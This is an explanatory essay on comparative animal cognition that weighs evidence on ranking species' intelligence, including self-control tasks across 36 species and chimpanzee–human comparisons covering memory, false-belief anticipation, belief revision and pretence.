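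A bird that is too afraid to approach an unfamiliar box gets the same score as one that can't work out how to open it. *Street smart* tested how wild birds of 12 species responded to objects made from natural materials, objects made from litter, and objects unlike anything they knew. Birds in towns approached the litter faster than rural birds did. Fear also changes with age, and the pattern differs between species. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a review of research on the crow family, reports that young Hawaiian crows fear new objects more than adults do, whereas ravens and carrion crows become more fearful as they grow up. A difference in scores between young ravens and young Hawaiian crows may therefore reflect how fearful each species is at that age.

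Whether an ape follows a pointing finger can depend on its history with people. Bräuer and colleagues argue that the pointing test makes little sense to a chimpanzee, because wild chimpanzees compete for food and seldom tell each other where it is. Chimpanzees do use such cues when the experiment is a competition. They also seemed poor at judging what others could see when begging from people, but did well when competing with another chimpanzee for food.

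**Training.** For years, pigeons seemed unable to grasp the idea of "same". In the standard test, the bird sees a sample picture, then gets food for pecking whichever of two other pictures matches it. With two pictures, there are only four possible displays, and a bird can memorise whether to peck left or right for each. With three pictures there are twelve, which makes memorising harder. Pigeons trained with three pictures, and required to peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, matched a new colour and a new shape as well as monkeys did. Both species then failed with two new shapes. This shared failure is especially good evidence that training had caused the earlier difference between pigeons and monkeys, since favourable conditions alone wouldn't make pigeons fail where monkeys do.

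### Bitterman's remedy and Macphail's challenge

Nobody can make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common unit of hunger. Bitterman's remedy was to vary the conditions systematically. The experimenter tests the fish when they are slightly, moderately and very hungry. If they don't get faster at any of these levels, hunger probably doesn't explain why rats beat them. The experimenter then varies the size of the reward, the brightness of the lights and other conditions in the same way.

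Varying the test conditions is a good way to rule out a particular explanation for an animal's failure, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five variables with five settings each give 3,125 combinations, and a fish might succeed in only one of them. The experimenter also has to think of the right variable. Researchers took a long time to suspect that the number of times a pigeon pecked the sample mattered. Bitterman saw the difficulty and asked whether anyone could ever rule out every such explanation.

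Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He offered this as a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference that researchers keep until the evidence excludes it. He denied both qualitative differences, where one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative differences, where one species uses a shared mechanism more efficiently. He exempted humans because he thought that only we have a mechanism for language. He argued that a rat outperforming a fish was no reason to call the rat more intelligent until someone had ruled out contextual variables as the explanation.

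The response to Macphail's hypothesis was mostly hostile. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall two commentators who called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence against it from experiments in which monkeys and pigeons sorted pictures into categories. Monkeys learned faster when they could sort by a single feature and ignore the rest, but pigeons did not. Macphail could have replied that some untested condition had hindered the pigeons, as the training did in the matching experiments.

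Macphail could have given the same reply to any result, which is the main weakness of his position. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review sympathetic to him, grants that it may be impossible to prove the hypothesis false, because nobody can be sure that every condition suited the species that failed. But the possibility of a hidden cause is not evidence for one. If pigeons keep failing after experimenters have tried the likely remedies, they are probably worse at the task, though a later experiment could show otherwise.

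*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* draws on the matching experiments to agree with Macphail about qualitative differences but disagree about quantitative ones. Monkeys learned to match with two pictures and one response to the sample, while pigeons needed three pictures and 20 pecks. The review proposes that this need for special arrangements is the main difference in intelligence, because a flexible animal copes with a wider range of conditions.

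The number of special arrangements a species needs to take a test is an unreliable measure of its intelligence, because primates design the experiments. A monkey has eyes and hands much like the experimenter's, so it is likely to need fewer arrangements whether or not it is more intelligent. The same review describes honeybees that easily learned a matching rule and then applied it across different senses, which it says no non-human primate has been shown to do, yet few people would conclude that bees are more intelligent than monkeys.

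### Thirty-six species and a transparent tube

In 2014, MacLean, Hare and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to give many species the same test. *The Evolution of Self-Control* combined results from 567 animals of 36 species, including elephants, apes, dogs, rodents and sparrows, to find out which kinds of animals are best at holding back an impulse that won't get them what they want.

In the A-not-B task, an animal found food in container A three times in a row. The experimenter then put food in A again but moved it to container B as the animal watched. Searching A again counted as a failure to control the old habit. Researchers gave this test to 344 animals of 27 species, with one test trial each.

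In the cylinder task, 439 animals from 32 species first learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at an open end. Experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one. The animal could now see the food, but still had to reach in at the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Each animal had ten trials.

Species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53. The best predictor of a species' score was its absolute brain volume, which accounted for 43% of the variation between species in the cylinder scores and 60% in the average of the two tasks. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3% of the variation in the average. Among primates, species with varied diets also tended to score higher, and diet and brain volume together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation. Social group size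 made no detectable difference.

There are good reasons to think these results are more than random noise. When different researchers tested separate populations of the same species at different sites, the scores agreed closely, with correlations of 0.95 for the cylinder task and 0.87 for A-not-B, although only five or six species could be compared this way. Field researchers also report tool use and new solutions to problems more often in the primate species that scored high.

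But the sample included only seven bird species, and none from the crow genus, *Corvus*. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to 5 ravens, 10 New Caledonian crows and 10 jackdaws, following the original procedure. The table combines their results with those of the ten best species from the 2014 study.

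| Species | Average score on the cylinder (%) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100 | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1 | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97 | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9 | 66.6 |
| Bonobo | 95 | 341.3 |
| Coyote | 95 | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4 | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 | 89.0 |
| Domestic dog | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3 | 127.1 |
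| Western scrub jay | 76.7 | 2.9 |

A jackdaw's brain is less than a sixtieth the size of a bonobo's, yet the jackdaws scored slightly higher. Brain volume therefore can't predict scores on this task for birds and mammals together. It still predicted scores among the ten bird species with results, and MacLean and colleagues' finding for primates also stands. Ravens and chimpanzees both got every trial right, so the test was too easy to show whether they have equal self-control.

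Experience with transparent objects also changes the results. When Kabadayi and colleagues looked at the original scores trial by trial, they found that zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange-winged amazons, a kind of parrot, improved over the ten trials. These birds may have been learning what a transparent wall is, in which case their early mistakes are weak evidence about impulse control. Children also need some experience with transparent objects to do well. The ravens, crows and jackdaws had all encountered transparent surfaces since they were young. This makes comparing them with apes fairer if the apes had too, but their lead over the sparrows may be partly due to upbringing.

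Even the size of the tube can affect how well a species does. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats could match apes and crows with large tubes but did significantly worse with smaller ones. An experimenter who used only small tubes would have ranked cats well below apes.

The A-not-B results are weaker still. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score. When MacLean and colleagues left it out, brain volume became a strong predictor of scores. Excluding it may be reasonable, since elephants rely heavily on smell and the test involves watching hands and cups, but a similar case could be made for excluding dogs and several other species. Among non-primates, brain volume did not predict scores with or without the elephant.

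Kabadayi and colleagues also object that each animal had only one trial, which gives a poor estimate of its performance. They add that searching the middle of the three containers counted as a failure of self-control, although no animal had ever found food there and so had no habit of searching it to resist. A later analysis of the data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, concludes that only monkeys and apes beat the one-in-three success rate of guessing, and that self-control of this kind is unique to them. That comparison included only three bird species and one rodent, so the other animals' failure to beat guessing is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

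Direct evidence also suggests that something other than poor self-control held the birds back. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016), in *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, suspected that New Caledonian crows failed the A-not-B test because they had trouble following a human hand as it moved food. Some crows practised tracking food that an experimenter moved, while others trained on an unrelated task that required self-control. The crows with hand-tracking practice were more likely to pass A-not-B afterwards, and Bastos and Taylor report that these crows did about as well as great apes.

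Some researchers also deny that the two tasks measure self-control at all. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praises the size of the database but argues that it does not show how self-control evolved. Self-control usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and an animal that bumps into a tube isn't choosing between rewards. Parrots, for example, can hold out for a better reward longer than most species, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* discusses whether the cylinder task measures their abilities well.

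### Are animals being marked on how human they are?

Bräuer and colleagues argue that researchers overrate human-like skills. Better controls would not answer this criticism, because it is about which abilities researchers choose to test.

Part of their evidence is that some animals are excellent at one thing and unremarkable at another. New Caledonian crows make tools to particular designs and can use one tool to get another, but they are worse than ravens and keas (New Zealand parrots) at most puzzles that involve pulling food up on a string. The crows can also learn to work together for food without seeming to understand why they need a partner. Dogs are outstanding at communicating with people, but they are worse than wolves at using physical clues to find hidden food, and they cooperate poorly with each other.

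Humans don't always do best on these tests either. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three. Pigeons given a version of this game learned to switch on nearly every trial, while people went on switching only some of the time. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people were looking for a rule that would win every time, though none exists. Rats have also outperformed people at sorting pictures when the categories didn't follow a simple rule.

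These cases are good evidence that species form at best a partial order. They are weaker evidence that each skill evolved separately, because these failures, like any others, may have causes other than a missing skill. Bräuer and colleagues report that orangutans outperformed captive chimpanzees on tests of inhibition, and suggest that food attracts chimpanzees more strongly because they face more competition for it. If so, the result may reflect motivation rather than a separate weakness in chimpanzee minds.

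Whether their complaint about human-like skills is fair also depends on the question being asked. A biologist who wants to understand dogs should study smell, but someone who asks which animals come closest to human reasoning can reasonably test reasoning, as long as they don't call the result a measure of general intelligence.

### When several tasks agree

Bastos and Taylor think some comparisons remain valid despite these problems. These comparisons use groups of related tests, including an easier version to show that an animal understands the basic procedure.

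In one such test, the experimenter hides food in a small container, moves the container behind several screens, leaves the food behind one of them and then shows the animal that the container is empty. To find the food, the animal must keep track of something it can't see. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can do this. Four species of lemur could follow the food only when they could see it move between hiding places. Ring doves could find hidden food but lost track of it when the experimenter moved it inside a container. Hunger, poor eyesight and fear of the experimenter are unlikely to explain the lemurs' failure, since these would have made them do worse on the easier version too.

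Other tests give broadly similar results. When shown that one of two cups is empty, an animal that can reason by exclusion will choose the other. Apes and several species of crow and parrot do this readily, and some capuchins manage it, but squirrel monkeys, rats and hamsters apparently don't. When an experimenter swaps two cups with food under one, primates and parrots can follow the food, while cats, dogs, pigs, goats, dolphins and bears fail or may be relying on simpler tricks. Keas and great apes can also compare proportions to judge which of two hidden samples is more likely to contain a reward, but capuchins seem only to avoid the jar with the largest number of worthless items.

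Bastos and Taylor argue that contextual variables should be harder to control between distant relatives, whose bodies and senses differ more. If all species were equally intelligent, distant relatives should therefore get the most different scores. Instead, apes score like parrots and crows, despite hundreds of millions of years of separate evolution, while many closer relatives of each group fail.

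This is a strong reply to Macphail, although it has gaps. Apes, parrots and crows all have good eyesight and handle objects a great deal, and many captive ones have spent years around people, so they may share favourable conditions as well as abilities. Researchers are also less likely to publish failures, as Bastos and Taylor acknowledge, and this can make a successful group look more uniform than it is. But conditions alone are very unlikely to produce much the same division across several different tests.

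The results support only a rough order. Apes and some birds did better than rats and hamsters on a family of reasoning tasks, but the results give no clear order among apes, crows and parrots, and they don't show how far apart any of the species are.

### Larger samples

Many species comparisons rest on a few animals at one site. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to fix this by running the same experiment in many laboratories and zoos. The need is clear in birds, where research on behaviour and cognition from 2015 to 2020 covered only about 1% of species, according to a review cited in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*.

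In *The Evolution of Primate Short-Term Memory* (2022), the ManyPrimates research collaboration tested whether 421 primates of 41 species could remember which cup hid a piece of food after short delays. Apes did best overall, followed by the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and then by the monkeys of the Americas and lemurs and their relatives. Closely related species had similar scores, and ancestry explained more of the variation than diet or social life did.

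This is some of the best evidence for an order of ability within one group of animals, and that order matches the traditional ladder quite well. The evidence covers only one kind of memory, though, and related species resemble each other in eyesight, hands and temperament as well as in memory. A larger sample makes a species' average more reliable, but it can't remove a bias that affects every member of the species in the same way.

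ManyBirds, its counterpart for birds, began by studying one of those biases, the fear of new objects. In 2025 it reported results for 136 species from 25 orders. Species with specialised diets were more fearful than those with broad diets, and migratory species were more fearful than resident ones. If a researcher puts food in an unfamiliar box, a migratory bird is therefore likely to hesitate more than a resident one, regardless of how well it can work out how to get the food.

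## How do chimpanzees compare with humans?

### Sixteen tasks for apes and two-year-olds

In the widest direct comparison of chimpanzees and people, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to apes and small children (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). They wanted to test two explanations of why human minds are unusual. Under the general intelligence hypothesis, a large brain makes all thinking more efficient, so children should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. Under their own cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and use these skills to acquire most of their other distinctive abilities. Children too young for school should then be well ahead of apes in dealing with people, but not in dealing with objects.

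The tasks make up the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten are physical, covering space, quantity and causes, and six are social. The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had done the tasks before. Each did the whole battery with one experimenter, in three to five hours spread over several days.

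On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each responded correctly about 68% of the time, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children were correct 74% of the time, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

| Task | What the participant had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where a reward was | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Track a reward that moved out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
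| Rotation | Track a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Track a reward as it changed places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Infer from a sound where the reward was | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Infer it from a change in how something looked | 83 | 68 | 64 |
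| Tool use | Get a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Tell working tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching the solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show a person where the reward was | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Suit a gesture to what a person was attending to | 59 | 34 | 26 |
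| Gaze following | Look where a person was looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, but their scores differed on individual tasks. Children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, and chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, which required using a stick and had only one trial. Without that task, the children would lead by about 80% to 63% on causes and by 73% to 67% on the physical tasks as a whole.

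A single task, social learning, also accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap. It consists of just three problems but counts as much toward the social score as communication or theory of mind (the understanding of what others want, see and believe). Without it, the children's lead would fall from 38 percentage points to about 20. That is still much larger than their lead on the physical tasks, so the results count against the general intelligence hypothesis either way. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the children's success with noises and shapes could also mean that humans are better at reasoning about hidden causes of all kinds, including other minds.

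The study also doesn't show that chimpanzees reason about objects as well as people do. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would presumably find most of these tasks easy. Herrmann and colleagues chose children too young for reading or arithmetic, to see what humans are like before school changes them.

Researchers have since given versions of the battery to other species, including ravens (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*) and lemurs (*The lemur baseline*). The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones. Macaques also did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks. Either chimpanzees understand others no better than lemurs do, which would be surprising given the experiments described below, or tasks that rely on a human demonstrator don't measure that understanding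 well in other primates.

### Upbringing and test conditions

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object to this study and eight others that compared apes with children. They liken the research to early IQ testing in the United States. The psychologist Carl Brigham found that recent immigrants scored lower than people who had lived there longer, and he blamed a decline in the quality of the newcomers rather than their unfamiliarity with English and American customs, though he later withdrew the claim.

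According to Leavens and colleagues, in nearly all of the nine studies the species differed in test setting, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. In one study, experimenters put toys less than 2 metres from one-year-olds and food 6 metres from apes. About half the children pointed from where they were, whereas all the apes went up to the food before gesturing. The experimenters concluded that only humans communicate with gestures from a distance. But when Leavens and others offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the distance used for the children, about half gestured from where they were.

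Experience is the most serious of these problems. A German two-year-old has watched people point every day since birth, yet babies still take about nine months to follow a pointing finger to something nearby. In another of the nine studies, apes did worse than children at using pointing to find hidden objects. But Leavens found that two of the apes, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, who had grown up in human surroundings, did about as well as the children. Leavens and colleagues also cite work by Jamie Russell and others as refuting the 2007 result. In that work, apes raised in close communication with people did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially on communication, and scored about the same as the two-and-a-half-year-olds. But very few such apes exist, and they may be unusual in other ways.

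Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. In a separate test of temperament, the children were shyer than the apes, and an ape's boldness made no difference to its social score. In earlier experiments with the same social tasks, it hadn't seemed to matter whether the partner was a human or another ape. The complaint about cages also applies less to this study than to some others, because the children also faced the experimenter through a window, though some apes had a mesh panel instead.

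General discomfort is a poor explanation for the chimpanzees' lower scores on the social tasks, because they worked with the same experimenters on the physical tasks and kept up with the children there. Unfamiliarity with human gestures is a better explanation, since it would lower the social scores without affecting the physical ones. The 2007 results are therefore consistent with both an evolved difference in social skills and a difference in upbringing.

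The best available evidence, from apes raised by people, suggests that both of these are right. Leavens and colleagues report that every ape raised in unusually close contact with humans has learned to point. None has learned to speak, even with much the same exposure to speech as a child, and the researchers accept this as a true difference between the species. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Both groups therefore think upbringing matters, but they disagree about how much better prepared a human child is to benefit from it.

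Leavens and colleagues also argue that no behaviour can prove that a particular mental state caused it, since an animal might have learned to behave that way without the mental state. I find this argument, in its general form, less persuasive than their first.

This would count equally against the apes' successes, including some that Leavens and colleagues cite in the apes' favour. It is a good reason to look for experiments that rule out the simpler explanations one at a time.

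### Ayumu's memory

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported a test on which a young chimpanzee beat university students. Inoue and Matsuzawa had taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the memory test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee or student had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Someone guessing would succeed on average once in 120 trials.

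The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the last of which is too short for the eyes to explore the screen. Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, did about equally well at all three times, and got about 79% of trials right at the shortest. The nine students did worse as the time got shorter, and Ayumu did significantly better than the students at 430 and 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

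But Ayumu had been practising with numerals on the screen since he was four, while each student had a single session of 50 trials. Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson raised the same objection in *Science* in 2010, and two students they trained did substantially better than Ayumu. The original claim is still widely repeated. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrects his own 2012 post, *Chimps 1, Humans 0*.

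Ayumu's performance is still remarkable, and most people who try the task without practice will do worse than he did. But it isn't evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, and results from four trained people and one outstanding chimpanzee can't show how the two species compare on average.

### Competitive games

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Christopher Martin and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play a kind of hide-and-seek on touch screens. Each player chose left or right. One earned food when the choices matched, and the other when they differed. Because a predictable player loses, both should mix their choices. Game theory gives the equilibrium, which is the proportions of left and right at which neither player can gain by changing.

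How often a player should choose each side depends on the other player's rewards. Suppose the matcher earns four pieces of apple for matching on the left and one for matching on the right, while the other player earns the same amount for either kind of mismatch. If the other player chooses left with probability *q*, the matcher expects 4*q* pieces from going left and 1 − *q* from going right. These are equal when *q* = 0.2, so the other player should go left only a fifth of the time, even though his own rewards are the same on both sides.

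The chimpanzees' choices were closer to the game's equilibrium than those of the people tested, who came from Japan and Guinea. The chimpanzees did better on this measure, but they may not have been thinking more strategically. They had long experience of working for food on touch screens, and a player who simply adjusts to recent wins and losses may approach the equilibrium without considering the opponent. A player who notices that an opponent favours one side can also earn more by departing from the equilibrium.

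*Reading wild minds* used competitive games to look for that kind of thinking. Seven primate species played against people, and the researchers used each animal's sequence of choices to estimate how much it considered what its opponent would do. Species with larger brains did better, but the size of their social groups made no difference. There was a gap between great apes and humans. The two studies can both be right, because playing moves in the right proportions and predicting a particular opponent's moves are different skills.

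### Predicting someone who is mistaken

For many years, experiments suggested that apes couldn't understand that someone can act on a false belief. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic test for children, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Apes can't answer in words, so they were given non-verbal versions. According to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans had shown no reliable evidence of passing these.

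In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues measured where apes looked instead of asking them to choose. The apes watched films in which a person saw an object, or a character dressed as an ape, go into one of two hiding places. While the person was away or not looking, the object was removed or the character left. As the person came back to search, an eye tracker recorded which hiding place the ape looked at first.

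In the first experiment, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either place looked first at the one where the person wrongly expected to find the target. Guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten. In the second, 17 of 22 did so, which is much less likely to happen by chance. The apes had seen the target leave, so they weren't looking where they themselves thought it was. *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2017) also describes two versions of the story, which help rule out simple rules such as always looking at the last hiding place.

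Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, proposed that the apes were responding to colours and movements in the films rather than to the person's beliefs, and suggested repeating the test with inanimate objects instead of actors. The researchers did so in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017). The apes still watched the key events, but they made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference for the correct place. This counts against Heyes's explanation, though having fewer looks also made a preference harder to detect.

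Another explanation is that apes have learned a rule that people search where they last saw something. Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, tested this by letting some apes discover that a screen which looked solid from a distance was solid up close, and letting others discover that it was see-through. Both groups then watched the same kind of film, in which an object moved while someone was behind such a screen. Only the apes that had found the screen solid anticipated that the person would search in the wrong place. A rule about what people do can't easily explain this, because the two groups differed only in their own experience of the screen.

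Together these experiments are good evidence that apes can anticipate what a mistaken person will do. They don't show that apes can do everything a child does with the idea of a false belief, such as explaining someone's mistake. Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors in 2007, summarizes 25 years of research in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) and credits great apes with understanding others' goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge. That is much more than you would expect from the 36% on the social half of the battery.

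### Changing their minds

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence. At the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes and gave the chimpanzee a clue to its location. The chimpanzee chose a box, received a clue pointing to the other one, and could then choose again. Clues were either strong evidence (seeing the food) or weak evidence (hearing something rattle).

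The first two experiments each tested 15 chimpanzees, according to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), and the animals switched more often when the weak clue came first. A simple preference could produce this result, since an animal that always trusts its eyes over its ears would behave the same way. The later experiments, described in 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, make that explanation less likely. When the experimenter removed the box with the strong evidence, the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak evidence over an empty one, so they hadn't forgotten or dismissed the weaker clue. They were also more likely to change their minds after a new kind of clue than after hearing the same rattle twice.

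In the last and most demanding experiment, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone would explain the rattle and remove the reason to expect food, but a leaf makes no such noise, so food might still be inside. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food behind blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple or a clear screen. The chimpanzees changed their choice significantly more often when the new information undermined the old. Jan Engelmann, a co-author, told 404 Media that nobody on the team had really believed they would.

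The remaining disagreement is about whether weighing evidence requires reflecting on it. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish reflecting on evidence from responding to it. A creature can respond to evidence without any awareness of its reasons, and Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* gives the example of an amoeba following chemical signals to food. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. The tests with the stone and the leaf show convincingly that the chimpanzees connected a noise with its cause, since neither object is food. But an animal could work out that the stone made the noise, and become less confident that the box contained food, without thinking about its own beliefs.

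In another study in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, 22 chimpanzees chose a box and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when only the competitor had seen good evidence than when only they had. The statistical support is weak, with a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the result holds up, chimpanzees treat another's choice as evidence when the other has seen better evidence than they have.

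### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Bonobos are a separate species from chimpanzees, but the two are equally closely related to humans. Kanzi, a bonobo, communicated by pointing to symbols on a keyboard and understood some spoken English. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) used these skills to test whether he could follow a game of pretence.

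In a test of Kanzi, a bonobo, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, then pretended to pour one of them back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. He received no reward for correct answers in the test trials. With an imaginary grape, he was right 68.9% of the time. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* also reports that he chose real juice over pretend juice 77.8% of the time in a check on whether he thought the pretend juice was real.

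Daniel Povinelli, a long-standing sceptic about ape minds, told Scientific American, in *Do apes have an imagination?*, that Kanzi may just have recognised which cup the researcher hadn't touched. The choice between real and pretend juice shows only that Kanzi could tell them apart, so it doesn't settle this. The grape test makes a chance result less likely, but if the experimenter again emptied one container and left the other alone, Kanzi could still have succeeded by choosing the untouched one. Bastos and Krupenye believe they excluded the key alternative explanations.

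Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, objected that Kanzi was tested only on following pretence, whereas two-year-olds also routinely invent it, for example by drinking from empty cups. There are anecdotes of apes inventing pretence, including one about a young wild chimpanzee who played with a leaf cushion on his head. Even on the generous reading, the experiment shows what one bonobo with a very unusual education could do. That is evidence of apes' potential, but it says much less about a typical bonobo, let alone a typical chimpanzee.

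### What chimpanzees have not been shown to do

Apes' failure to speak is weak evidence about their minds, because speech also requires fine control of the voice. Signs and symbols are a fairer test. Herbert Terrace and colleagues taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim in the 1970s. They reported in 1979 that his utterances stayed at an average of between one and two signs, whereas children's grow steadily longer. His longer strings of signs were mostly repetition. Kanzi, a bonobo, did better at understanding language. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he responded correctly to 72% of several hundred new spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But the girl soon began to speak in full sentences, and nobody has shown an ape telling a story or holding a conversation as an ordinary four-year-old can.

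Apes also have trouble with a more basic symbolic skill, reversing a learned association. A child who learns that a certain colour is called "red" can usually also pick out the colour on hearing the word. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009), which repeats the claim about the young chimpanzees' superior memory, reports that chimpanzees were less proficient than humans at this kind of reversal, at imitation and at matching information across the senses.

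Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the best-known case that such failures have a common cause. *Darwin's mistake* (2008) rejected Darwin's view that humans and other animals differ mentally only in degree. They accepted that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but argued that only humans can reason about relations between relations, which means comparing things by their roles rather than their appearance. In their view, this one ability underlies human analogy, grammar, causal explanation and theory of mind.

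In one test, a chimpanzee sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. The correct answer is BB because its shapes are also identical to each other, even though neither appears in the sample. Some chimpanzees have passed, particularly after training with tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and colleagues replied that these chimpanzees might be comparing how varied each display looks, which would let them choose BB without any idea of sameness. One measure of variety, entropy, is 0 for a display of identical items and log₂ *n* for *n* different ones, so it is 1 for two different shapes and 4 for 16. Monkeys and pigeons tell same from different much more easily with many items than with two, as expected if they rely on variety.

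This explains some successes well, but it becomes less convincing when sceptics need a new explanation for every experiment. The 2008 argument also predates the strongest evidence against it. The test with the two kinds of screen closely resembles one that Povinelli had called for, and the test with the stone in the box required chimpanzees to relate one piece of evidence to another. Neither test shows that chimpanzees can handle the elaborate structures found in language or mathematics. The difference between chimpanzees and humans here is probably large, as Penn and colleagues argue, but it may not be absolute.

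There is also little evidence that chimpanzees look for explanations. In experiments that Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii published in 2001, children and chimpanzees learned to stand blocks upright, then tried one that a hidden weight made impossible to balance. Children often turned it over and inspected it, apparently to find out what was wrong, whereas the chimpanzees mostly kept trying to stand it up. Hanna Schleihauf, who led the 2025 study of belief revision, thinks human reasoning is special because "we give and ask for reasons" in discussion.

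It is less clear whether chimpanzees teach. Wild chimpanzee mothers in the Republic of Congo have given their termite-fishing tools to their young, who then fished more while the mothers fed less. Biologists often count this as teaching, because the mother's behaviour helps a less skilled animal to learn. Nobody has shown that chimpanzees regularly demonstrate a technique and correct a learner's mistakes, as human parents and teachers do. This matters for cumulative culture, because a skill is harder to build on if learners must rediscover it.

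### Several distances from the same results

The table sets out how chimpanzees compare with people on the main tasks, and with which people.

| Ability | People in the comparison | Result for chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stick to get a reward | Two-year-olds | Well ahead, on one trial |
| Tracking and counting hidden things | Two-year-olds | Ahead on some tasks, behind on others |
| Copying a solution | Two-year-olds | Far behind, with upbringing unmatched |
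| Remembering briefly shown numerals | Practised adults | One chimpanzee level or behind |
| Playing the equilibrium in simple games | Adults | Closer to it than people were |
| Anticipating a mistaken person's search | No direct comparison here | Good evidence of success |
| Revising a choice when evidence changes | No direct comparison here | Good evidence of success |
| Sentences, conversation and explanation | Children of four or older | No comparable ability shown |

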